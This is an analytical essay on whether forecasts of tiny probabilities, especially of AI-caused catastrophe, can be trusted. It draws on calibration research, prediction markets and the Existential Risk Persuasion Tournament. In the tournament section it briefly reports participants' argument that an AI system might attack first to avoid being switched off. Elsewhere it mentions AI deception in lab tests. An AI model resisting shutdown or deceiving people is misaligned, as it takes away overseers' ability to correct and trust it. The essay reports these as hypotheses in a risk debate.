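The recalculation shows that people can detect overestimated risks, but only with many independent, similar questions. Each of these conditions is hard to meet for the risks that matter most.

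A track record on 300 questions provides less evidence if the same events decide many of them. Suppose someone gives each of 300 banks a 1% chance of failing this year and none fails. Banks tend to fail together in a crisis, so a quiet year shows mainly that there was no crisis. If the banks formed ten independent groups of 30, and the banks in each group always failed or survived together, there would be a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of seeing no failures even if the 1% was exactly right. Recruiting more forecasters doesn't solve this, because a hundred people answering the same three questions provide 300 forecasts but only three outcomes.

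The questions must also be similar enough that an error on some suggests an error on the others. If G says 1% for both dam failures and coups, his total might come out right because he overestimates one and underestimates the other. And 300 questions about dams would be little help in judging his 1% for a catastrophe caused by AI, which has no obvious reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this lack of a reference class as a separate objection, and adding questions about other things cannot answer it.

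A platform that asked 30 unrelated questions of this kind each year, all resolving within the year, would take ten years to reach 300 questions and a century to reach the 3,000 needed for a stated probability of 0.1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push forecasters towards high numbers. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecast that is too low much more than one that is too high, so they think that someone with a wide range of estimates should rationally report the higher end. But under any proper score, her best report is the mean of her range, as they acknowledge in a note. Suppose she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The mean is 0.505%, which is about half the higher estimate and about 50 times the lower one. Reporting the mean isn't an overestimate, because if half of such events have a 1% chance and the other half 0.01%, then 0.505% of them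 will happen and her forecasts will be calibrated.

### How well calibrated are low forecasts in practice?

Psychologists have long found that people overestimate the chances of rare events. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, summarise this work and add that people avoid probabilities close to 0% and 100%. One explanation is that forecasts near either end of the scale have more room to err towards the middle. A person who should say 1% can be four points too high but only one point too low, so on average her errors push the forecast up. Averaging many people's forecasts may not remove this tendency.

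Forecasts on public websites show a similar bias. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, examined Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site where people record and score their own predictions. On both, forecasters tended to overestimate the chance that a question would resolve "yes", and the bias seemed to grow with the time to resolution. However, that result covers forecasts at all probabilities, and the bias may be different for those below 5%.

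Prediction markets provide much more data. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 5 cents implies a probability of about 5%. Economists have found that in many betting markets cheap contracts lose money on average and expensive ones do better, a pattern known as the favourite–longshot bias. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites a classic study of more than 20,000 horse races in which bettors overestimated the chances of unlikely winners. It also warns that a market can be accurate overall without being calibrated at every price. For example, election markets have beaten polls over long periods, but that doesn't show that their 2-cent contracts were priced correctly.

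Kalshi, a US prediction market, shows the same pattern. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, analysed more than 300,000 of its contracts and found that cheap ones won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees. In a summary of the paper, they report very large average losses on contracts below 10 cents. Fees explain part of any shortfall, because a buyer who pays them has to win more often than the price alone implies.

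The picture is less clear on Polymarket, another large prediction market. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million trades made between November 2022 and March 2026. They calculated what buyers of cheap contracts would have earned by holding them to the end, and the answer depended on how they combined the purchases:

| How the purchases count | Return below 10 cents | Return below 5 cents |
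|---|---|---|
| Every dollar equally | −19.35% | −17.94% |
| Every contract equally | −6.30% | −0.53% |
| Every group of related contracts equally | +4.09% | +8.04% |

A group might contain one contract for each candidate in an election. At most one of 20 unlikely candidates can win, so their contracts are far from 20 independent tests. Groups with many contracts tended to have worse returns for buyers, and giving every contract equal weight counts each group once for every contract in it.

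Returns can also mislead about calibration. When every contract counts equally, cheap contracts lost 6.30% on average, yet they paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. This is possible because a tiny error becomes a large percentage loss on a contract that costs a cent or less.

Buyers made about 100 million purchases below 10 cents in markets that had resolved, but because these purchases were not independent, the 95% interval for the return per dollar is wide. It runs from −47% to +8%, so it is unclear whether buyers lost or made money overall. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe left out purchases at 2 cents or less, the interval narrowed to between −35% and −13%. Buyers clearly overpaid between 2 and 10 cents, and most of the uncertainty came from the cheapest contracts, which are the most relevant to very rare events.

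A loss of 19.35% per dollar and 0.23 percentage points per contract implies an average price of about 1.2 cents, so events that the market priced at 1.2% happened about 1.0% of the time. Given the interval, the true frequency could be from about 0.6% to 1.3%. As a group, these cheap contracts were therefore probably not overpriced by more than a factor of two, far less than the eightfold difference between 3% and 0.38%.

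The bias also varies by subject. Counting every dollar equally, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that contracts below 10 cents lost 46% in politics and 13% in cryptocurrency. In sports they gained 18%, but the interval was wide enough to include a large loss. A market price also isn't quite a forecast. People may buy a longshot because they enjoy the gamble, and when traders differ in their beliefs or their appetite for risk, the price may not equal their average belief.

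Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to study how the meaning of a price depends on the subject and the time remaining. Political prices were too close to 50%, especially long before the outcome, so unlikely events were even less likely than their prices implied. On Kalshi, weather prices in the last two days were too extreme. Le measured this with a slope that multiplies the logarithm of the odds. Prices should be more extreme if the slope is above 1 and less extreme if it is below 1. Kalshi's slope was 1.73 for politics more than a month ahead and 0.69 for weather in the last hour. Going by these slopes alone, a 5-cent contract would imply a probability of about 0.6% in politics and about 12% in weather.

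Le left out prices below 5 cents or above 95 cents, because a one-cent change near the ends of the scale affects the slope too much. Kalshi's prices can't go below 1 cent anyway, so on events rarer than 1% the whole market is in G's position.

Correcting two forecasts about AI with a slope like this would not show which is closer to the truth. Political questions more than a month ahead seem the nearest match, and their slope of 1.73 would turn a forecast of 3% into about 0.24% and a forecast of 0.38% into about 0.007%. The two forecasts would then differ by a factor of 37 instead of 8.

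## Does forecasting skill carry over to other kinds of question?

Using a slope from political markets to correct a forecast about AI assumes that both kinds of forecast err in the same way. People make a similar assumption when they trust a superforecaster's probability of an AI catastrophe because she did well on elections and wars. For her record to support that forecast, five things have to be true:

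1. Her good score came from skill and not from luck.
2. Her skill extends to subjects on which nobody has scored her.
3. It extends to events that are decades away.
4. It extends to probabilities of 1% or less.
5. It extends to events that have never happened.

There is good evidence that accurate forecasters have real skill, and fairly good evidence that this skill carries over to short-term questions on many subjects. There is little evidence about long-term forecasts, and almost none about forecasts of very small probabilities or unprecedented events.

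### Skill and luck

Testing the best forecasters from one set of questions on another set helps distinguish skill from luck. If they had only been lucky, they would be average on the second set. The Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters by their first-year results, and they easily beat everyone else in the second year, though working in teams probably helped them. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) report in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that a growing body of research finds forecasting skill to be a stable trait. In their own data from two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, intelligence measured beforehand consistently predicted accuracy.

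Even if forecasting skill is a stable trait, the best forecasters tend to lose part of their lead the next year, because some of it came from luck. If scores in two successive years have a correlation of 0.6 and the same spread, someone who beat the average by 0.10 in the first year should beat it by about 0.06 in the second.

Forecasters are harder to compare when they have answered different questions. Item response models, which come from educational testing, are designed to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) argues that these models usually measure skill more accurately than raw scores do.

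Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, used such a model to find good forecasters without waiting months for outcomes. They gave people short tests of numeracy, graph reading and similar abilities. Leaving aside scores at the very top and bottom of a test, the model predicts a person's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, as:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(β + αθ))

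Here θ is the person's ability, β is how easy the test is, and α is how strongly the score depends on ability. If β is 0 and α is 1, someone of average ability (θ = 0) should score 0.50, and someone with θ = 1 should score 0.73. A test with α near zero gives everyone about the same score, so there is no point in using it.

Merkle and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 170 people, recruited on Facebook, each answered 15 forecasting questions about economics, politics and entertainment. They report that scores on the tests they selected were highly related to forecasting accuracy in a second study, with a separate group of more than 1,000 people.

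The same project produced *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a paper led by Mark Himmelstein about a one-hour test. Results on the test explain 75% of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy, a correlation of about 0.87. Two abilities predicted accuracy even after the researchers allowed for general intelligence: sensitivity to base rates and Bayesian reasoning (changing a probability by the right amount when new evidence arrives). The top fifth of test-takers forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters.

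Two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the test. Some of the rest may have owed their tournament records partly to luck. Others may have done well through persistence, such as updating their forecasts every few days, which a one-hour test can't measure.

### Other subjects

The test predicted accuracy on a wide variety of events, which suggests that much of the skill is general. The item response model is not independent evidence for this, because it assumes that a single number can describe each person's ability. Merkle and colleagues call that assumption "surely incorrect", but they accept it because they want one number that predicts accuracy.

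Better evidence comes from people who forecast outside their own field. In Tetlock's early research on political experts, those forecasting outside their specialty were no less accurate than those who claimed expertise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with specialists on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The tournament covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Superforecasters therefore matched the specialists without specialist knowledge, but this may be because neither group had much skill, since simple algorithms did roughly as well as the forecasters in this tournament.

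Training is relevant too, because a lesson that helps on many subjects for a long time must have taught something general. In early laboratory studies, people who practised giving probabilities became less overconfident, but the benefit faded and carried over poorly to other tasks. Training worked better in the Good Judgment Project. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts from the project, made by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. They found that about an hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year, on questions from many fields.

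The training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, use statistical models where possible, and watch for common biases. Its effect was large in proportion but small in absolute terms. Forecasters were overconfident by only about three percentage points on average, and by one point if they had both training and a team. Everyone was still answering the same kind of geopolitical question at the end of the year, so we can't tell from the study whether the training would help with events decades away.

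### Longer horizons

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found little useful evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Old forecasts were often too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but didn't define "reliable". Most forecasters gave no probabilities, and there was usually no baseline for comparison.

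A follow-up study that Open Philanthropy commissioned also had problems. In 1975, a forecaster described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The study marked the forecast as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

Tetlock's early research provides some better figures. He had written that experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but the decline was smaller than Open Philanthropy's reviewer had expected from that description. Experts' calibration error was 0.023 for forecasts one or two years ahead and 0.026 for those mostly three to five years ahead. Their discrimination fell from 0.027 to 0.021. The decline was small, but the experts had very little skill even in the short term. If we treat these figures as the two parts of Murphy's decomposition, their forecasts were slightly better than the base rate in the short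 term and slightly worse in the longer term.

Superforecasters seem to do better than ordinary forecasters at the longest horizons that the Good Judgment Project covered. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were close to chance at telling events from non-events. Superforecasters were well above chance, and roughly as good as they were at 125 days. Open Philanthropy thinks this is compatible with their accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer periods, but a year is a short period from which to extrapolate to 2100.

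The best long-range evidence comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups forecast whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test. The 1997 group also forecast whether countries' borders would change or regions would secede. The researchers chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance.

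| Questions | Share that happened | Always the base rate | Always 0% | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear powers, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear powers, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
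| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, the nuclear experts had a skill score of about 50% against the base rate (1 − 0.05/0.10), while the border experts had only about 12%. These results are impressive for forecasts made at about one country a minute, especially against a base rate that nobody could have known in advance.

But the base-rate rule ignores differences between countries that any newspaper reader could see. A slightly better rule would give 50% to the five countries that Tetlock and colleagues list as having weapons programmes (North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya), and to India and Israel, which already had the bomb but had not declared it. It would give everyone else 0%. These seven countries account for 12 of the 42 questions at 25 years, since the researchers asked about India and Israel only in 1988. The rule would score 0.25 on each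 of the 12 and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.07. That beats the non-experts' 0.08 but not the experts' 0.05. (Anyone who designs such a rule now knows how things turned out, so the comparison slightly favours the rule.)

The nuclear result also depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year. Tetlock and colleagues found a significant difference between experts and non-experts (p < 0.001), but their test treated each country at each horizon as a separate case.

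The researchers checked whether a different history would have changed the result. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, the experts' lead would have grown slightly, because they had given Iran a higher probability than the non-experts had. If weapons had also spread to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, the lead would have shrunk from 0.03 to 0.02.

A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), measured how well forecasters told events from non-events. Its measure is the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, so guessing scores 0.5. On nuclear questions, experts scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while non-experts fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On border questions, both groups fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

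Tetlock and colleagues favour an explanation by Daniel Treisman, who commented on the original study. He thinks expertise helps most when events have regular causes that are not obvious to everyone. A country needs certain technology and strong motives to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists know what to look for. Borders change for many reasons, so knowing about one dispute helps little in forecasting the next. On this view, long-range forecasting skill depends on the subject, and finding it for nuclear proliferation doesn't mean it exists for AI.

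The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use nuclear weapons in combat, which is closer to the catastrophes that matter here:

| Average forecast of nuclear use within | Nuclear experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in those 25 years, so the experts have the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. That difference comes from a single outcome. The experts gave 25 years without nuclear use an 89% chance and the non-experts gave it 82%, so the evidence favours the experts by a factor of only 1.09. If someone had used a nuclear weapon in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. Trusting the experts more would also hardly change a forecast for the coming century, because the two groups gave nearly the same forecasts for 50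 and 100 years.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* leaves open whether short-run accuracy is linked to accuracy five to eight years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to answer this question when the tournament's 2030 questions resolve.

### Very small probabilities

The long-range study doesn't help us judge forecasts of 1% or less. Its forecasters could choose only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and the researchers told them to round down if they thought the probability was closer to zero than to 10%. Forecasters who believed 4% and 0.001% therefore gave the same answer. As a result of the rounding, 65% of all answers were zero.

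Moore and colleagues' data are slightly worrying on this point, because overconfidence was greatest among the most confident forecasts. A person who gives an event a 1% chance is 99% confident that it won't happen. If such events happened 4% of the time, her error would be only three percentage points, but the events would be four times as likely as she said.

That is the opposite of the favourite–longshot bias in betting markets. In the long-range study, the direction of the error depended on the subject. At 25 years, forecasts were on average six percentage points too high for nuclear proliferation and three points too low for border changes. So someone correcting a superforecaster's 0.38% forecast of human extinction from AI would not know whether to raise or lower it.

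### Events with no precedent

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record, however long, could justify trusting a forecast of AI catastrophe. They imagine a forecaster with a very accurate record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. Her record would not change our minds, because we don't expect skill at forecasting elections to carry over to aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction from AI is just as unlike anything forecasters have had to predict before.

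Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity is a matter of degree. An insurer can use past accidents to estimate a driver's risk, although the estimate may vary by perhaps 20% with the choice of data. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but also belonged to wider classes such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

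The alien example is less decisive than it seems, because most people think an alien landing is extremely unlikely to begin with. Suppose we give it one chance in ten million, and the forecaster's announcement is 100 times as likely if aliens are coming as if they are not. We should then raise our estimate to about one in 100,000, which still isn't worth worrying about. Equally strong evidence would raise a probability of 1% to about 50%. Our indifference to her announcement therefore doesn't show that we should give her record no weight.

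Tetlock and colleagues describe a more general objection, which is that we could give the best forecasters no extra weight only if we were certain that some break with the past had made their records worthless. This is correct, but it only establishes that the extra weight should be above zero, and it could still be too small to matter.

An event that has never happened can also have a well-founded probability. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often a catastrophic one will occur. We trust that estimate because of the physical model, regardless of who calculates it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI forecasters have no comparable model, so they have to rely on their track records to earn trust.

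Supporters of AI forecasting reply that we can test forecasters' understanding of AI on nearer questions, such as how AI systems will do on a test next year, whether a law will pass, or how much a company will spend on chips. Forecasts on these questions depend partly on the same beliefs as a forecast about 2100. If AI keeps advancing faster than someone expects, we have a reason to doubt her when she dismisses the danger as hype. The same should apply to someone who keeps expecting disasters that don't come.

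This reply narrows the gap for only part of the forecast. The probability of an AI catastrophe is roughly the chance that someone builds a sufficiently powerful system multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if they do. Suppose two people both put the first chance at 60%, but one puts the second at 5% and the other at 0.63%. Their overall forecasts are then 3% and 0.38%, the medians of the AI experts and the superforecasters. The two people could agree on every question about AI progress for the next ten years and still differ by a factor of eight on the chance of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that the forecasters' written reasons were most speculative about what would happen once powerful AI existed.

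Questions about smaller failures could test some of that second part. Forecasters could predict how often AI systems will act against their instructions, or whether companies will stop using a system after a serious incident. Even then, someone has to judge how much we can learn about stronger systems, which people might fail to control, from weaker ones that they managed to control.

### Which habits could transfer

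Some parts of forecasting skill are ways of reasoning that don't depend on the subject. The clearest case is coherence, which means that a person's probabilities are consistent with each other. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Adding the yearly risks wrongly gives 100%, and averaging them wrongly gives 1%. A forecaster who avoids such mistakes about nuclear war should be able to avoid them about AI, and anyone can check today whether they do.

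In the long-range study, forecasts at 10 and 25 years differed from the correct formula by an average of 8 percentage points and from simple addition by 10. People who started at 10% or more usually raised their later forecasts too little. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, because someone who gives AI extinction a 0.001% chance each year and someone who gives it 1% can both be coherent.

The habit of using base rates can carry over to other kinds of question, but it works only if there is a suitable reference class. A superforecaster asked whether AI will kill large numbers of people will probably remember to check how often new technologies have done so. She still has to decide which technologies to count and how much AI differs from them, and her record on elections is little help with that.

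Skill at updating on evidence should transfer to some extent, since the arithmetic is the same for every question. The difficult part is judging how strong a piece of evidence is. Someone who follows elections learns from hundreds of results how much a three-point lead in the polls raises a candidate's chance of winning, but nobody has learned in this way how much an AI system's deception in a laboratory test should raise the probability of extinction.

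That kind of knowledge requires feedback from the field itself. Tetlock and colleagues expected experts' advantage to depend on whether they could get it, and Moore and colleagues list a lack of it as one possible reason Tetlock's early experts were overconfident. Forecasters also lack feedback on very small probabilities, because hardly anyone has answered enough questions to learn the difference between 1% and 0.1%.

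### Probability and the size of the loss

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, has a different objection. Even if tournament forecasters were good at estimating the chance of a disaster, he thinks, this would tell us little about how much harm to expect. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put the argument mathematically. Let P(x) be the chance of a loss greater than x. The expected loss from all events above some threshold K is:

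expected loss = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx

where the integral runs over all losses above K. A tournament question such as "Will a war kill more than a million people?" asks only for P(K). That gives us the first term, which treats every such war as if it killed exactly a million people. The integral adds the deaths beyond the first million, and it can be far larger.

How much larger depends on how quickly P(x) falls as x increases. Suppose the chance of a war with more than a million deaths is 1% a year, so the first term is 10,000 deaths a year. For many extreme losses, P(x) is roughly proportional to 1/x^α, where a smaller α means enormous losses are more common. If α is 3, the expected loss is 15,000 deaths a year. If α is 0.5 and deaths can't exceed 8 billion, it is about 1.8 million. Two people who both forecast 1% will get the same Brier score, even if one expects over 100 times as many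 deaths as the other.

Taleb and colleagues say that α is well below 1 for both pandemics and wars. They also show that small errors in a probability can mean huge errors in the size of the event. If α is 0.5, a tenfold error in the probability becomes a hundredfold error in the loss that has that probability of being exceeded.

Taleb and colleagues were replying to a 2022 article by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, who called the choice between better probabilities and more attention to extreme risks a "false dichotomy". According to Taleb and colleagues, Tetlock and his co-authors argued that yes/no forecasts from tournaments can provide information about extreme risks and help flag them.

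The formula partly supports Tetlock's side, because it integrates yes/no probabilities. Forecasters could estimate the chances of more than 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion deaths, and their answers could be combined into a rough expected loss. But when α is small, the highest thresholds matter most, and nobody can build a record on those questions. Taleb and colleagues are therefore right that skill at the lowest threshold is weak evidence of skill at estimating the total.

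Taleb and colleagues also doubt that better probabilities help anyone decide. They ask whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would matter in practice. For most decisions it probably wouldn't. The gap between 0.38% and 3% is only slightly wider in percentage points, but it would change the decision about any precaution that costs between 0.38% and 3% of the loss it would prevent.

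The objection that yes/no questions don't measure an event's size is much weaker for human extinction than for wars and pandemics. Extinction kills everyone, so the death toll can't exceed the question's threshold. If we count only people alive at the time, the expected number of deaths from extinction is its probability multiplied by the world's population. A catastrophe defined as killing at least 10% of people could kill at most ten times that minimum. In both cases, most of the uncertainty is about the probability.

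## Do accurate forecasters hold different views on AI catastrophe?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the same people made forecasts about both human extinction and ordinary short-term events. Researchers found almost no connection between participants' accuracy on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. However, superforecasters predicted AI progress less accurately than the experts did.

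### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock applied for funding in 2021, not long after the philosopher Toby Ord published his personal estimates of the risks to humanity. Karger, an economist and a research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he and Tetlock had found no systematic survey of what experts and good forecasters thought about these risks. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject poorly, partly because early signs of distant outcomes are hard to find.

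The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but she seems to have swapped the numbers, because her table counts 88 superforecasters on the AI questions. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

They went through four stages:

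1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that each had both kinds of member, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to revise.

Everyone answered the existential risk questions and a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. They also had to explain their forecasts, and Karger thinks they wrote more than five million words.

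The organisers set money aside to reward accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule. They also gave prizes for the comments that teammates found most useful. For questions about later dates, they paid participants for predicting other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. The published forecasts for 2100 are mostly participants' own beliefs, which they were not paid for.

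The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided who counted as an expert. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, members of a charitable movement in which many people worry about AI. The superforecasters were also self-selected. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

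### What they forecast

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table gives the median forecasts for events caused by AI.

| AI will cause | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| A catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
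| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Proportionally, the groups disagreed most about the near future. The experts' forecast of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100.

Superforecasters and experts disagreed less about whether an AI catastrophe would end in extinction. If we divide each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe, superforecasters gave a catastrophe by 2100 about an 18% chance of ending in extinction and experts gave it 25%, though this is only a rough guide to what individuals believed. The two groups therefore disagreed mostly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity.

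Participants who gave low forecasts argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that people would defend themselves, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down the millions who live in remote places. They also expected governments to regulate AI and keep it away from critical systems. Those who gave high forecasts replied that companies would hand over control because AI was more efficient, that an AI system might attack first to avoid being switched off, and that it might only have to succeed once.

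Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004% by 2100, so the experts did not give higher forecasts for everything. Karger thinks the groups agreed because these events have a usable base rate. Still, people who gave high forecasts for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so a general belief that civilisation is fragile may explain part of the disagreement about AI.

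### Four months of argument

At the first stage, the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap had shrunk by about half in percentage points, but the experts' forecast was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

Dropouts, rather than persuasion, may explain some of that change. A commenter on the institute's announcement cites dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were more likely to drop out, the experts' median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger thinks dropouts made it harder to measure persuasion but did not affect the final forecasts much.

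The debates also varied in quality. Karger remembers an expert basing a forecast on Ord's book, and a superforecaster asking why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion. Participants who commented on the announcement complained of slow replies and hasty notes, and one described his teammates as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions too far in the future for them to be shown wrong. As evidence, it reports that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones. But a person who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is much more powerful would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

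A later project tested whether more time would help. It brought together 22 people who were either very worried or very sceptical about AI, and each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. At the start, the worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. Karger says the two groups understood each other's arguments well by the end but had hardly moved closer together.

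### How the way of asking changes a tiny probability

The institute also asked several hundred members of the public about the same risks. Their median forecasts for 2100 were 2% for extinction from AI and 5% for extinction from any cause, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers.

The researchers then showed these people eight or ten events with known low probabilities and asked again. The median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to one in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The median for extinction from any cause fell to one in 15 million.

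Karger attributes this to the examples, which may have helped people who rarely think about the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. One commenter on the institute's announcement thought people gave lower answers because the second version used odds instead of percentages. Another expected the very unlikely examples to matter more. The second version seems to have changed both, so we can't tell from the survey how much each change lowered the answers.

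The new answers may be no better than the old ones. When the researchers removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. They may have meant only that extinction from AI was as unlikely as anything on the list, in which case neither 2% nor one in 30 million is their real estimate.

As of September 2024, the institute had not tried this on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. But even a much smaller effect could matter. A commenter imagined that the new format lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000. The superforecasters' 0.38% would then become about one in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about one in 330,000, so the two groups would nearly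 agree.

Researchers can test such formats on rare events with known frequencies. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about one in 300,000, she raised her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. So showing people known probabilities doesn't always lower their forecasts.

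Karger accepts that lightning has a base rate and extinction from AI does not. He suggests working up to the harder case through intermediate questions, such as the chance of dying from lightning 50 years from now, for which today's rate is only a partial guide.

### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

The 38 resolved questions, out of 172 in the tournament, covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles.

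A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. So the questions distinguished good forecasters from poor ones, even though they did not separate the experts from the superforecasters.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says these did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A good score on these questions is therefore not strong evidence that a person can foresee a sudden break with the past, such as an AI catastrophe.

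The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which would put it ahead of roughly 84% of them. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The gain from combining forecasts offers little help with the extinction forecasts, because the median of everyone's answers there depends heavily on how many superforecasters and how many AI experts the organisers recruited.

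The institute also compared each person's accuracy with their forecasts of long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was significant. Karger had predicted this in the 2024 interview. He pointed out that the most and least worried participants had given similar short-run forecasts, so the outcomes could not show much difference in accuracy between the two groups.

### What a correlation near zero can show

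A study of this size would probably miss a weak relationship. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation must be at least 0.15 away from zero with 169 people, and at least 0.22 away with just the 80 experts. The true correlation would have to be about 0.21 with 169 people, or 0.31 with 80, for the study to have an 80% chance of getting a significant result.

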